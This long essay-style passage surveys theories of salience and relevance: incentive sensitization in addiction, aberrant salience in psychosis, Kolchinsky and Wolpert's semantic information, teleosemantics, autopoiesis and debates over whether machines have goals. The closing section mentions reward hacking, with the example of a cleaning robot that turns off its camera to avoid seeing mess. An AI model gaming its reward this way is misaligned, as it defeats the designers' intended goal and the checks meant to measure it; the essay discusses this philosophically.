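Addiction gives better evidence that the weight a cue carries can differ from what a person values. Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated, intermittent drug use can sensitise a vulnerable person's dopamine system, so that it reacts more and more strongly to the drug and its cues. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or declines. Sensitisation can last for months or years after the last dose, which would explain why someone who sincerely wishes to stop can relapse long after withdrawal has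 ended. It would also explain why a cue can matter so much. In a meta-analysis that Robinson and Berridge cite, a one-unit increase in measures of craving and responses to cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse.

In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They felt nothing from either, said that both were worthless, and often insisted that they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. The drug had influenced their choices without causing pleasure or any desire that they could report.

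The older explanation is that addicted people take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but object that relieving distress would then cure addiction, and often it does not. Their own incentive-sensitization theory cannot explain addiction by drug exposure alone, because by their figures only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. They rely on differences in vulnerability to explain who does. Some researchers also argue that opioid use does not require the dopamine system. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) acknowledge the controversy but argue that the theory does cover opioids.

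Recent work on alcohol supports the theory that wanting is separate from liking. *Alcohol Cues Invigorate Aversion‐Resistant Alcohol Drinking* (2026) reports that cues for alcohol increased drinking even after the experimenters made the drink bitter with quinine. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) calls the theory useful but incomplete, because it explains why motivation rises but not why the processes that normally limit it fail. The two ideas are compatible, since a person might well have both heightened motivation and weakened limits on it.

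The colour that had once earned people a few cents kept slowing their searches after the payments stopped, but only by milliseconds. A drug cue can dominate a person's day. Many people who are trying to give up a drug feel its pull more strongly than any other, but would say that their children or their health matter more. It is hard to see why the strength of that pull should be a better measure of importance than their own judgment.

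### Salience without a cause in the world

In addiction, the cue at least once led to something the person liked. But in *Psychosis as a State of Aberrant Salience* (2003), the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposes that in psychosis salience can become attached to almost anything. He starts from evidence that people with schizophrenia produce and release more dopamine than other people when they are psychotic. He suggests that their brains release it at times unrelated to what is happening around them, so that whatever they are perceiving or thinking about seems significant.

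Patients' descriptions of the early stages fit this well. One said, "I became fascinated by the little insignificant things around me." The experience may last for days or years, and the patient feels a need to explain it. On Kapur's account, a delusion is the explanation the patient arrives at, using ideas from his own culture. A patient in Toronto, for example, may decide that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police are behind it all. The belief brings relief, and he then sees newspaper headlines and strangers' glances as confirmation.

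Kapur thinks antipsychotic drugs, which block dopamine receptors, work by reducing salience. In a 1956 experiment, rats learned to avoid a bell that signalled an electric shock. After a dose of an antipsychotic, they stopped avoiding the bell, though they could still move and still reacted to the shock. Patients often report that a delusion "doesn't bother me as much", but continue to believe it for years. The drug seems to make the idea matter less to patients before it changes whether they believe it.

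The theory remains influential, and *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (2026) lists misplaced salience among the standard neurobiological explanations of how delusions form. But direct tests have given it less support. In *Are delusions and/or referentiality associated with aberrant reward prediction error (RPE) signaling?*, García-León, Fuentes-Claramonte and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 78 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 43 healthy people as they learned which of two pictures was more likely to win them a ten-cent coin. If dopamine release at the wrong times produces false prediction errors, and these cause delusions, the most deluded patients should show the strongest error signals.

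The researchers found the opposite. As a group, the patients differed from the healthy people only in two small areas at the back of the brain, which have no recognised role in reward. Patients with more severe delusions showed weaker error signals in several regions, as, broadly, did those who more often felt that events referred to them personally.

García-León and colleagues mention two ways the theory could still be right. Chaotic dopamine release might mask the genuine error signals, or brain scans, which measure changes over seconds, might miss millisecond bursts of dopamine. All the patients were also taking antipsychotics, though adjusting for the dose did not remove the result. These points are reasonable, but the theory is difficult to test with a scanner if it can fit both stronger and weaker signals.

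Other recent findings are also mixed. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (2025) compared computational models of hallucinations and gave low priority to those based on faulty reward learning. According to *Two Coordinates for Dopamine in the Basal Ganglia* (2026), the increase in dopamine function appears most consistently in one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and not in every group of patients. *The association between aberrant salience and psychotic experiences in general population twins* (2024) cites two studies that linked misplaced salience to mild psychotic experiences and two similar ones that found no link. In a trial of a psychological treatment for young people, *Exploring Candidate Mechanisms of Change of EMIcompass* (2026) found that misplaced salience fell but did not account for any change in early symptoms. That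 analysis included only 86 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

The evidence against the theory mainly weakens versions that rely on reward prediction errors. Kapur preferred Berridge and Robinson's account of dopamine to the one based on prediction, so a weak error signal does not directly refute his version. His description of what patients experience has held up better than any proposed mechanism for it.

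The word "aberrant" implies a standard for how much weight a headline or a stranger's glance should have had. The patient's own sense of significance cannot be that standard, because it is what has gone wrong. The standard is easier to find for the salt-deprived rat, which will die without sodium however strongly the lever attracts it.

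## Measuring which information a system needs to survive

The salt-deprived rat suggests that information is important to a system if the system would be less likely to survive without it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who object to scientists assigning goals to a system from outside, turned this idea into a measure. They define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that the system needs to continue existing. They intend the definition to cover any physical system, living or not.

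To measure which information a system needs to survive, a scientist divides the world into the system and its environment, then chooses a time span and a viability function, which measures how well the system maintains its own existence. The scientist then scrambles some of the correlations between system and environment, usually in a simulation or a thought experiment, and lets events run for the chosen time. Finally, the scientist compares the system's viability with what it would have been without the scrambling.

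Suppose many walkers each stand at a different fork. Each knows which branch leads to water and which of two farmers owns the field, so each has two bits of information about her surroundings. Viability here is the chance of being alive in three days, and anyone who takes the wrong branch dies. All the walkers survive if their knowledge is left intact. They also survive if someone shuffles their beliefs about the farmers, so that each walker gets another walker's belief. If someone shuffles their beliefs about water instead, half of them take the wrong branch and die.

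The viability value of information is the difference that scrambling everything makes:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(fully scrambled)

For the walkers this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The information/viability curve shows the highest viability the system can have with each amount of information left intact. For the walkers it is 0.5 with no bits and 1 with either one or two bits. Semantic information is the smallest amount that leaves viability unchanged, which here is one bit. Semantic efficiency is that amount divided by the total mutual information between system and environment, so the walkers' efficiency is 0.5. In an example from Kolchinsky and Wolpert, a system has one bit about where its food is and 1,000 bits about other things, so its efficiency is about 0.001.

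Different sets of information may each be enough for a system to survive. If a walker knows of two springs and has time to reach only one, a scientist could scramble her knowledge of either spring without harming her, but not her knowledge of both.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the test with rocks, hurricanes and birds. Swapping rocks between fields would make them no more likely to crumble into dust within a year. A hurricane needs a constant flow of heat from warm sea to cold air, but moving it to another patch of warm Caribbean sea would leave it in much the same condition an hour later. Information therefore has very little viability value for either. But a bird that remembers where it hid food would be more likely to starve within the year if it were moved to an unfamiliar forest, because its memories would no longer match the hiding places.

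The hurricane's low score depends partly on which swaps the scientist allows. If the comparison also included ordinary air over land, scrambling would put some hurricanes over deserts. Over several days they would die out there, so a hurricane's position over warm water would start to look like useful information.

### Viability as low entropy

The viability function that Kolchinsky and Wolpert themselves use is not the chance of being alive but negative entropy:

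V = −H(Xτ)

where Xτ is the state of the system at the end of the chosen time, τ. The idea is that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange an organism's atoms would make a living organism. For the bacterium *E. coli*, they cite an estimate that the possible arrangements outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. If the bacterium's final state is highly uncertain, it is very unlikely to be one of the living ones. Low entropy is therefore necessary for staying alive, though not sufficient.

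They tested their measures on a simulated agent that starts in the middle of five places in a row, one of which contains food. The agent knows which one, which amounts to 2.32 bits of information. It walks toward the food, eats when it is no more than one place away, and dies if it goes too long without eating. The researchers scrambled its information by degrees, making some of the places indistinguishable to it. Merging the middle three did no harm, because the agent can eat food in any of them immediately. Any further merging made some agents starve. The remaining distinction, between the left end, the middle three and the right end, carries 1.37 bits, so the agent's semantic efficiency is about 0.6.

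Scrambling all the information lowered viability by 22.1 bits, because some agents went the wrong way and starved, and the model gives death an entropy of 100 bits. Dividing 22.1 by the original 2.32 bits gives about 9.5, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the thermodynamic multiplier. Acquiring a bit of information takes the same minimum energy as lowering a system's entropy by one bit, so a multiplier above 1 means the information is worth more than the minimum energy needed to acquire it.

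Information can be worth vastly more energy than is needed to acquire it. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules of energy is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the system has time to try only one. One bit of information about the hamburger's location is then worth half a million joules on average. Acquiring that bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

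Information can also have negative value, meaning that an agent would do better without it. In another version of the simulation, the agent walks away from wherever it believes the food to be. It still has 1.37 bits of semantic information, since those bits affect whether it lives, but the viability value is −13.7 bits.

### A forager with a noisy sensor

The five-place agent has all its information at the start, whereas most animals keep collecting more. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the two kinds stored and observed semantic information. They measure incoming information by transfer entropy,

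T = I(Xₜ₊₁; Yₜ | Xₜ)

which is how much the present state of the environment, Yₜ, reveals about the system's next state, Xₜ₊₁, to someone who already knows the system's present state, Xₜ.

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied this to a simulated forager that burns fuel at a steady rate and dies when it runs out. The forager moves in a straight line until it senses food within a distance R, then turns toward the food and keeps going until the food is within its reach, r. The researchers added noise to the sensor, so the forager set off in a random direction within some angle of the correct one. They used its expected lifetime as the viability function and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

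A little noise barely changed the forager's lifetime. Beyond a level the researchers call the semantic threshold, its lifetime fell steeply.

The threshold follows from the geometry of reaching the food. Suppose the forager senses food 10 metres away and has a reach of 5 metres. If it sets off at an angle θ to the right direction, its path passes 10 × sin θ metres from the food. It can still collect the food if that distance is 5 metres or less, so an error of up to 30 degrees costs it only a slightly longer journey. A sensor that is always accurate to within 30 degrees either way narrows the direction down to a sixth of the circle, which takes log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. In general the threshold is

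T = log₂(π / arcsin(r/R))

with the angle in radians. The forager's speed and the rate at which it burns fuel do not appear in this formula.

The same geometry explains why a bit of information adds most to viability near the threshold. Each additional bit halves the range of possible errors. With 0.58 bits, the forager may be wrong by up to 120 degrees either way, and it collects a quarter of the food it senses at 10 metres. With one more bit, the limit falls to 60 degrees and the forager collects half the food. With another, the limit falls to 30 degrees and it collects all the food. A further bit can only shorten its journeys slightly. Lifetime does not rise in exact proportion to the food collected, but Sowinski and colleagues found that viability gained per bit also peaked at the threshold.

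Changing the forager's speed or giving it other ways of searching did not move the threshold, but the value of the information did depend on the circumstances. If food is so plentiful that a forager keeps running into it by chance, the forager can live almost indefinitely with a completely random sensor.

### What a bacterium can afford to miss

In *Semantic Information in MC*, Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider the forager oversimplified because the model gives it the location of the nearest food. Many bacteria have to find food by chemotaxis, following changes in the concentration of a chemical. They swim straight while the concentration rises and tumble in random directions when it falls.

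The researchers simulated a bacterium on a grid. It counts the food particles in and around its own square, up to nine, and starves after 20 steps without food. The researchers removed information by capping the count. With a cap of four, for example, the bacterium cannot distinguish four particles from nine.

Lowering the cap from nine to four barely reduced survival, but caps of three and below reduced it markedly. The amount of information the bacterium needed also depended on the food supply. To keep survival within 10% of its best level, it needed a cap of three when food was scarcest and four when there was two or three times as much food. It needed the higher cap because, where food is plentiful, a bacterium with a low cap often reaches its maximum count and cannot tell which way the concentration rises. When food was scarcest, survival rose roughly in proportion to transfer entropy,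 without the plateau that appeared when there was more food.

In a talk summarised by Deppe, Jorswieck and colleagues (2026) in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems*, Maurizio Magarini, who worked on this study, concluded more broadly that a bacterium does not have to maximise mutual information to have the best chance of survival, and that survival is more closely related to transfer entropy. In the simulation, mutual information measures how closely the bacterium's position matches that of the food, while transfer entropy measures how much the food affects the bacterium's next move.

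Real bacteria may also lose most of the information available at their surface without needing it, according to *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026). The paper cites a model fitted to experimental data by Brumley and colleagues, in which results varied by only a few percent across a wide range of noise levels. Noise may even help a cell by producing occasional long runs that take it to new patches of food.

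A rival hypothesis is that evolution pushes sensors to gather as much information as they can. The evidence reviewed in *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026) is mixed. *E. coli* seems to come close to the best possible information transfer for climbing a chemical gradient, but potassium channels in animals have evolved toward transmitting less information, and single mammalian cells transmit only enough for a yes-or-no decision. The findings on *E. coli* may be compatible, since a cell could lose most of the information that reaches it and still use the rest almost as well as possible.

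### Synthetic cells and laboratory tests

Researchers have also applied the theory to synthetic cells, which are tiny compartments made from proteins, lipids and other molecules. In *Synthetic Cells Extract Semantic Information From Their Environment*, Ruzzante, Del Moro and Magarini (2023) simulated synthetic cells that detect a signal molecule from cancer cells and respond by producing a drug that kills the cancer cells.

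Synthetic cells are not yet alive, so they have no survival to measure. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* explains that researchers can instead measure the cells' success at a preset task. This substitute may be useful to engineers, but it brings back the assigned goals that the theory set out to avoid. Stano (2023) points out in *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life* that the designer of such a machine-like cell decides which signals it responds to, and that the signals have meaning for the designer.

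At the other extreme of size, *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) treats the life of a whole planet as the system. In this model, two populations of daisies regulate the planet's temperature as its star grows brighter. This paper, too, identifies a threshold in the mutual information that the daisies need to stay viable.

In simulations like these, a programmer decides what the system can sense and what will kill it. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, propose experiments on real chemical systems. One would put self-copying molecules into a flow reactor, a vessel with a constant inflow and outflow, and vary the light. Some types copy themselves faster in weak light and others in strong light, so the mixture at any moment reflects recent light conditions. If past light helps to predict future light, this memory should increase the output of new molecules in proportion to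 the mutual information between successive conditions.

Another proposed experiment would grow a "chemical garden" under a changing voltage and gradually make the pattern of changes more complex. If the garden's internal state became more complex along with the pattern, that would suggest it was picking up information about the voltage. But the garden might do this without lasting any longer as a result, so Bartlett and colleagues count the information as semantic only if there is a feedback by which processing it makes the system more viable.

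### Choices left to the scientist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their results depend on where the scientist draws the boundary between system and environment. One example they mention is an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic person's blood sugar and supplies insulin. If the device is part of the environment, the information that keeps her alive is information her environment has about her, so a measure of her information about the environment leaves it out. If the device is part of the system, the information is internal to the system. They suggest separate measures for these cases, but the scientist still has to decide which case applies.

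The time span over which survival is measured matters just as much. Scrambling a bird's memory of where it hid food makes no difference to its survival after ten minutes, because no bird starves that quickly, or after 200 years, because every bird is dead by then. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) likewise notes that the amount of semantic information depends strictly on when viability is calculated. For people, Kolchinsky and Wolpert recommend a span between a tenth of a second and a century. An approaching car matters most at the short end of that range, while a family history of heart disease matters most nearer the long end.

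They suggest that a scientist could make these choices more objectively by looking for the boundary, time span and starting conditions that give the most semantic information. The same search might find the agents in a physical world, since they propose that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. However, they leave open which of their measures to maximise. There may also be several good answers, since an ant and its colony could both score highly, even though information that helps the colony may get the ant killed.

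Negative entropy also has problems. A frozen bird is highly ordered, but it is dead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a system can have low entropy without being able to maintain itself, and that it could even become a different kind of thing while keeping its entropy low, since humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy. They consider using the probability that the system is in a viable state, but this requires a list of viable states, which would be extremely hard to draw up even for *E. coli*. Distance from thermal equilibrium is another option, but it is undefined for many systems that depend on a flow of heat. Sowinski et al. and Brand et al. measure lifetime or survival directly, which is easy in a simulation because the programmer has defined death.

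There is also some disagreement about whether the system or the scientist defines viability. Sowinski and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, describe it as defined from within the system. The 2018 paper acknowledges that the scientist determines the viability function, but gives three reasons to prefer this to assigning a goal: a viability function applies to every physical system, continued existence is a precondition for almost any other goal, and it may eventually be possible to derive the function from how the system and its environment behave. The second reason is probably the most persuasive, because the walker has to stay alive whether she wants to survey fields, write novels or look after her children.

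### Goals that do not serve survival

The things people live for can matter to them without helping them survive. Suppose the walker loves local history and knows who has owned every field in the valley since 1700. Scrambling this knowledge would not shorten her life, so all of it is meaningless under the theory.

A parent's sacrifice is a harder case. A father knows that his daughter is upstairs in a burning house, and he runs in to save her. If someone scrambled that knowledge, he would be more likely to survive. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, the information is semantic because it affects whether he lives, but it has negative value, as it does for the agent that walks away from food. They use negative value to explain how a system can misrepresent the world. But the father knows where his daughter is and what the fire may do to him, so he is not mistaken about anything.

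Brand and colleagues' definition gives a different result. It counts only the information a system needs to keep its viability from falling by more than a set amount. The father would be more likely to survive if he lacked his knowledge, so none of it counts. Under this definition, his daughter's location is as meaningless to him as the ownership of a field.

A defender of the theory could count the whole family as the system, so that the father's knowledge helps it survive. Evolution gives a reason to do so, because his genes may survive in his daughter. *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* notes that Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately leave evolution out, and proposes to reconnect their theory with it. But a measure of what the family needs does not show what matters to the father, and it would not help if the child upstairs were a stranger's. An account of what is important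 to him has to include his goal of keeping the child alive, even if he dies pursuing it.

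## Where an agent's goals come from

The father who runs into the burning house is pursuing a goal that is plainly his own, though it may kill him. A thermostat also has a goal in a minimal sense, but most people would say the goal belongs to the householder who set the dial. If importance is relative to goals, then whether anything is important to the thermostat depends on what makes a goal an agent's own. A goal could come from someone who assigns it, from a history of selection, or from the work an organism does to stay alive.

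An assigned goal can organise sophisticated behaviour. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, describes the control centre of Britain's National Grid, which monitors millions of sensors to keep the power lines at 400 kilovolts. The centre forecasts demand and bad weather, and if millions of people make coffee at once, it has a power station in Snowdonia release water stored near a mountain top. But engineers chose 400 kilovolts because people want electricity, and they could choose another figure.

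Assignment cannot be the source of every goal, because a designer needs goals in order to assign one. If those came from another designer, that designer's goals would need explaining too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* makes a similar point about minds, that a theory of how thoughts come to be about anything cannot rely on functions that depend on somebody's thoughts. An assigned goal might still become the agent's own. Children get many of their goals from their parents, and a soldier can come to care about a mission that someone else chose.

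### The frog and the fly

Natural selection is an obvious candidate for the source of goals because it needs no designer. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce. On the most popular philosophical account, a part's function is whatever selection favoured parts of that type for doing. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say it is failing.

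Teleosemantics extends this idea to minds, holding that what a mental state is about depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. The philosopher David Papineau applies this to goals, arguing that a desire is for whatever effect led past selection to favour it. People still want food because wanting it led our ancestors to eat, so the goal of that desire is eating.

Much of the debate concerns a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Usually this is a fly, which the frog eats, but it also snaps at a black pellet flicked past it. If the state in the frog's brain represents a fly, or food, then the frog has made a mistake about the pellet, but if the state represents a small dark moving thing, the frog was right and was only unlucky that the pellet wasn't food.

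Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, but he saw that such functions are hard to determine. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The tiny magnets have then failed if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have worked correctly if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

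Ruth Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the state. In the frog, this is the prey-catching system, whose function is to feed the frog. In the past it succeeded only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the state means that there is frog food there. Similarly, she argues that a beaver's tail splash means danger because diving for cover helped other beavers when there was danger. The signal need not be fully reliable, as long as it was right often enough for diving to benefit the beavers overall.

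Karen Neander objects that a frog's visual system cannot detect nutrition. Selection can favour only responses that a system has, and the frog's responds to size, darkness and motion. She concludes that the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving, and she thinks this also fits how scientists explain frog vision.

Jerry Fodor thought that natural selection could not determine whether a frog's goal is to catch flies or to catch small dark moving things. If nearly all the small dark moving things around a frog are flies, snapping at either is equally useful. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes, so a heart can be selected for pumping blood and not for making a thumping sound, even though it always does both. But this doesn't settle the frog's case, because the frog found its prey by detecting small dark things and benefited from eating them because they were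 nutritious, so both properties helped cause its success.

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, separates two difficulties in saying what an animal's neurons represent. The example is a dragonfly whose specialised neurons help it catch its prey 95% of the time. The first difficulty is that a chain of causes leads from the mosquito through the light on the dragonfly's eye to the firing of its neurons, and the neurons might represent any link. Millikan can answer this, since the light on the eye did not feed dragonflies. The second is that the mosquito is small, nutritious and free of poison, and all of these properties helped the dragonfly. Artiga argues that Millikan's theory does not determine which of them the neurons represent.

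This dispute matters less for importance than it may seem, because Neander's answer describes what triggers the frog's response and Millikan's describes why the response is useful. The frog could be detecting a dark spot even though food is what is important to it, just as the walker heads for green plants because she needs water.

Evolutionary history can leave an animal's goal unclear. The frog's ancestors detected a small dark thing, caught it, digested it, survived and had offspring. Selection favoured each step because it led to the next, so any of these steps might be the frog's goal. Having offspring is a poor choice for the goal in humans, since people may want sex without wanting children.

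Paul Pietroski illustrates the difficulty with imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation allows some of them to see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the kimu's brain state represents a place with fewer snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a group of them to reach a red flag. It wants to see red, even though selection favoured that desire because it kept kimu safe, so the benefit that explains why a desire evolved can differ from what the desire is for.

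New desires are also a problem for Papineau's version. If someone wants to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns, probably nobody has wanted this before, so selection cannot have favoured it. He could reply that people build new desires out of older concepts that do have a history of selection. That is sensible, but then selection no longer fixes the person's goal directly.

### A being with no history

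Suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, its molecules form an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. This duplicate, called Swampman, has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing. If functions come from selection and learning, no part of him has a function, and his thoughts are about nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who favour naturalistic theories of the mind, in which this case was the main obstacle to accepting teleosemantics.

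If the lightning instead made a duplicate of the walker at the fork, the duplicate would also have a dry mouth, look at the same green plants and turn right. Yet teleosemantics seems to imply that the duplicate does not want water.

Its defenders can reply that the theory is about what goals really are, so such intuitions count for little. People can recognise water without knowing its chemistry, and a liquid that merely looked like water would not be water. Swampman's states might likewise only look like wants. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about biological functions, but less convincing about importance. The duplicate will die within days if she does not drink, so it seems that water is important to her whatever her past.

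### Organisms that have to make themselves

The philosopher Hans Jonas based his account of purpose on this kind of present need. Unlike a stone, which can last by keeping the same matter, an organism must constantly replace its matter or die, so its existence depends on what it does. Jonas concluded that even the simplest organism is concerned with its own survival.

*Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) combined this with the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Varela and Humberto Maturana had developed in Chile in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products continually regenerate the network and separate it from its surroundings. For example, a cell's metabolism builds the membrane that holds in the molecules the metabolism needs.

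Weber and Varela argue that organisms really do have purposes, whereas Immanuel Kant had argued that people have to think of organisms as if they had purposes but cannot know whether nature contains any. In their view, a cell has the purpose of keeping itself going, and things around it acquire meaning in relation to that purpose. Sucrose, for example, becomes food only when a bacterium swims toward it and uses it to stay alive. The bacterium's own organisation makes some conditions good for it and others bad, so scientists do not have to choose a measure of viability for it, as they do in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method.

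Weber and Varela move quickly from the fact that a cell keeps producing itself to the claim that this is its purpose. A critic could accept that sugar helps a bacterium continue and still deny that continuing is good for the bacterium, just as oil helps an engine keep running without running being good for the engine. Following Jonas, they answer that we know purpose firsthand through our own wish to go on living, and can recognise it in other creatures that struggle to survive. This argument is fairly persuasive for dogs but less so for bacteria.

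*Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) identifies a different gap. Self-production is all or nothing, because at any moment the network is either regenerating itself or has broken down. Suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls below 10 units. It is producing itself at both 80 units and 12, so by that definition alone it is doing equally well at both levels, and a fall from 80 to 12 is not bad for it.

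Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity. An adaptive system responds to whether it is moving toward or away from the limits of its own survival, and can turn back before it reaches them. Under this account, a cell that has fallen from 80 units to 40 and is still falling has something to correct. Thirst works this way, sending the walker to look for water long before dehydration would kill her. With adaptivity, a living system's situation can be better or worse by degrees. But adaptivity depends on self-production. A thermostat also corrects a trend before it goes far, but the limits it keeps within are not the limits of its own survival.

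### Can an algorithm meet the problem of relevance?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, use these ideas to argue that living things differ fundamentally from computers. One of them is Vervaeke, whose earlier theory of opposed processes took the agent's goals for granted. Their argument has this structure:

1. Something is relevant to a system only if it helps or hinders a goal that is the system's own.
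2. A system has goals of its own only if it manufactures itself and is in danger of perishing.
3. Algorithms, and the machines that run them, do not manufacture themselves, and people outside them supply their goals.
4. Therefore nothing is relevant to an algorithm, and it never even meets the problem of finding what is relevant.

The first premise is plausible if "relevant to a system" means important to it. But the frame problem concerns which facts bear on a task, wherever the task came from. A robot given a goal by its designers still has to find which facts bear on that goal, and it can fail, as Dennett's robots did when the bombs went off. So the conclusion follows only in the sense that nothing matters to the algorithm itself.

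Jaeger and colleagues argue separately that algorithms cannot solve the problem either. An algorithm works in a "small world", where a programmer has fixed the possible objects and operations in advance. Organisms live in a "large world", where nobody could list everything that might be relevant, so they must turn vague problems into definite ones before applying any rule. Jaeger and colleagues compare this to Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich and consistent formal system leaves some truths unprovable.

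The comparison is only an analogy. A program might find the features it needs without a complete list of them, which is what Lormand's fallible rankings were meant to do. Language models now routinely turn vague requests into definite tasks. Jaeger and colleagues would call this mimicry, but if it is, mimicry can solve much of the practical problem.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is supported by the claim that a system has no reason to act unless it can perish or at least suffer damage. But suppose the walker became indestructible. She would no longer need water, but she might still want to know who owned each field in 1700, and it is hard to see why she would stop caring about her friends.

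A defender could say that these interests are left over from her mortal life, and that no being could acquire them without once having been at risk. This may be true, but it needs more support than the fact that every agent we are sure has goals of its own is alive. It also changes the premise, because danger would then explain only how motivation first arose. An agent could still pursue goals that have nothing to do with survival, or that conflict with it, as the father's does.

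The third premise is trivially true of an algorithm, because an algorithm is an abstract procedure and cannot starve. The fairer comparison is between an organism and a physical machine. The premise also holds for today's computers, which do not build and repair their own parts, but only because of how engineers make them. If a machine did manufacture itself, the argument would be no reason to deny that it had goals. Jaeger and colleagues could still argue that its goals came from how it was organised rather than from running a program.

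### Pendulums, power grids and bacteria

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, try to express self-production and adaptivity in mathematics that a designer of artificial agents could use. Their mathematics comes from the free energy principle, a very general relative of the predictive theories of the brain. The principle starts from surprise. An observation with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p, and Shannon's entropy is the average surprise over all possible observations. A fish is nearly always in water, so finding itself on land is very surprising, and flopping back in reduces the surprise. Free energy is never lower than the surprise and is easier to calculate. A system that keeps its free energy low will tend to stay in its usual states, which for an organism are states in which it is alive.

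Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that this description covers too much. When two linked pendulums come to swing together, a scientist can describe each as inferring what the other is doing. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system chooses its actions based on the free energy it expects in the future. They cite a simulated bacterium that learned to follow chemical gradients this way, and suggest that adaptive active inference captures what Di Paolo meant by adaptivity.

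They suggest that a robot's patterns of behaviour could sustain themselves, much as a habit lasts only as long as someone keeps acting on it. Engineers would then not have to build a robot with a metabolism, which has proved very difficult. Self-sustaining patterns would also help to explain goals that go beyond survival. The walker's habit of reading old land records could create its own standards, so that a missing volume would be a real loss to her even though it would not shorten her life. But an addiction also sustains itself, and the addicted person may want to be rid of it.

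Critics of the free energy principle object that a system which keeps returning to a steady state loses its history, whereas an organism can change permanently, as a caterpillar does. They also argue that the mathematics applies only where system and environment influence each other symmetrically, while an agent actively regulates its exchange with the environment. In reply to the first objection, Kiverstein and colleagues argue that a system can keep passing near several stable patterns without settling into any of them. They admit that the models needed to show this had not yet been built.

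Nave thinks the principle is inadequate for a more basic reason. A system that minimises prediction error returns to its expected state after a disturbance, but so does a pendulum. If that is all it takes to have a goal, then either pendulums have goals or talk of goals is only a convenient way to describe complicated machinery. Adding foresight does not solve the problem, because the National Grid's control centre has foresight too.

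The control centre depends on its own success to some extent, because it runs on the electricity it regulates. But if the power fails, its copper wires and silicon chips stay intact, and someone can switch it on again later. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane are unstable, and without energy to rebuild them they fall apart for good. The contrast is not perfectly sharp, since some bacteria can survive for years as almost inactive spores. Nave concludes that only the bacterium has its own existence as a goal.

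She thinks autonomy requires more than processes that depend on one another, which is how many enactive theorists define it. Evaporation and rain depend on each other in the water cycle, but nobody thinks the weather has goals. She relies instead on "closure of constraints". A constraint directs a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. In an organism, the constraints direct energy into rebuilding one another, so the whole set lasts only while it is working. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends the same idea as a way to establish that purpose has a place in nature, which Kant doubted we could do.

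Nave is right that the bacterium and the control centre differ, but it is less clear that the difference gives the bacterium goals. Suppose engineers rebuilt every part of the control centre, including its wires, from materials that crumble within a week, and added machinery that used the grid's power to keep replacing them. The centre would then seem to meet her condition, although its forecasts and decisions could be the same as before. Some people will think that 400 kilovolts now matters to the centre, while others will think that the engineers have made it worse. Nave accepts that her account will not persuade some people, including those who want to reduce minds to atoms and those who allow agency only to humans.

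### Mortal computers

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, asks what an AI system would need to value anything at all, a precondition for sharing human values. His answer depends on hardware. Digital computers suppress the small random fluctuations in their parts so that a program runs identically on any suitable machine. In living things, Kiefer argues, action arises from such fluctuations, which the body's structure channels. He calls this "mortal" computation, borrowing a term for software that is lost when its hardware fails. In his view, a digital system can store knowledge but has no desires, because a desire has to generate action from within.

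He thinks this explains why AI systems are prone to reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess may turn off its camera. But living things do much the same when they seek saccharin, or drugs they know are ruining their lives. If having a mortal body does not prevent this behaviour, then finding it in machines is weak evidence that machines lack motivation.

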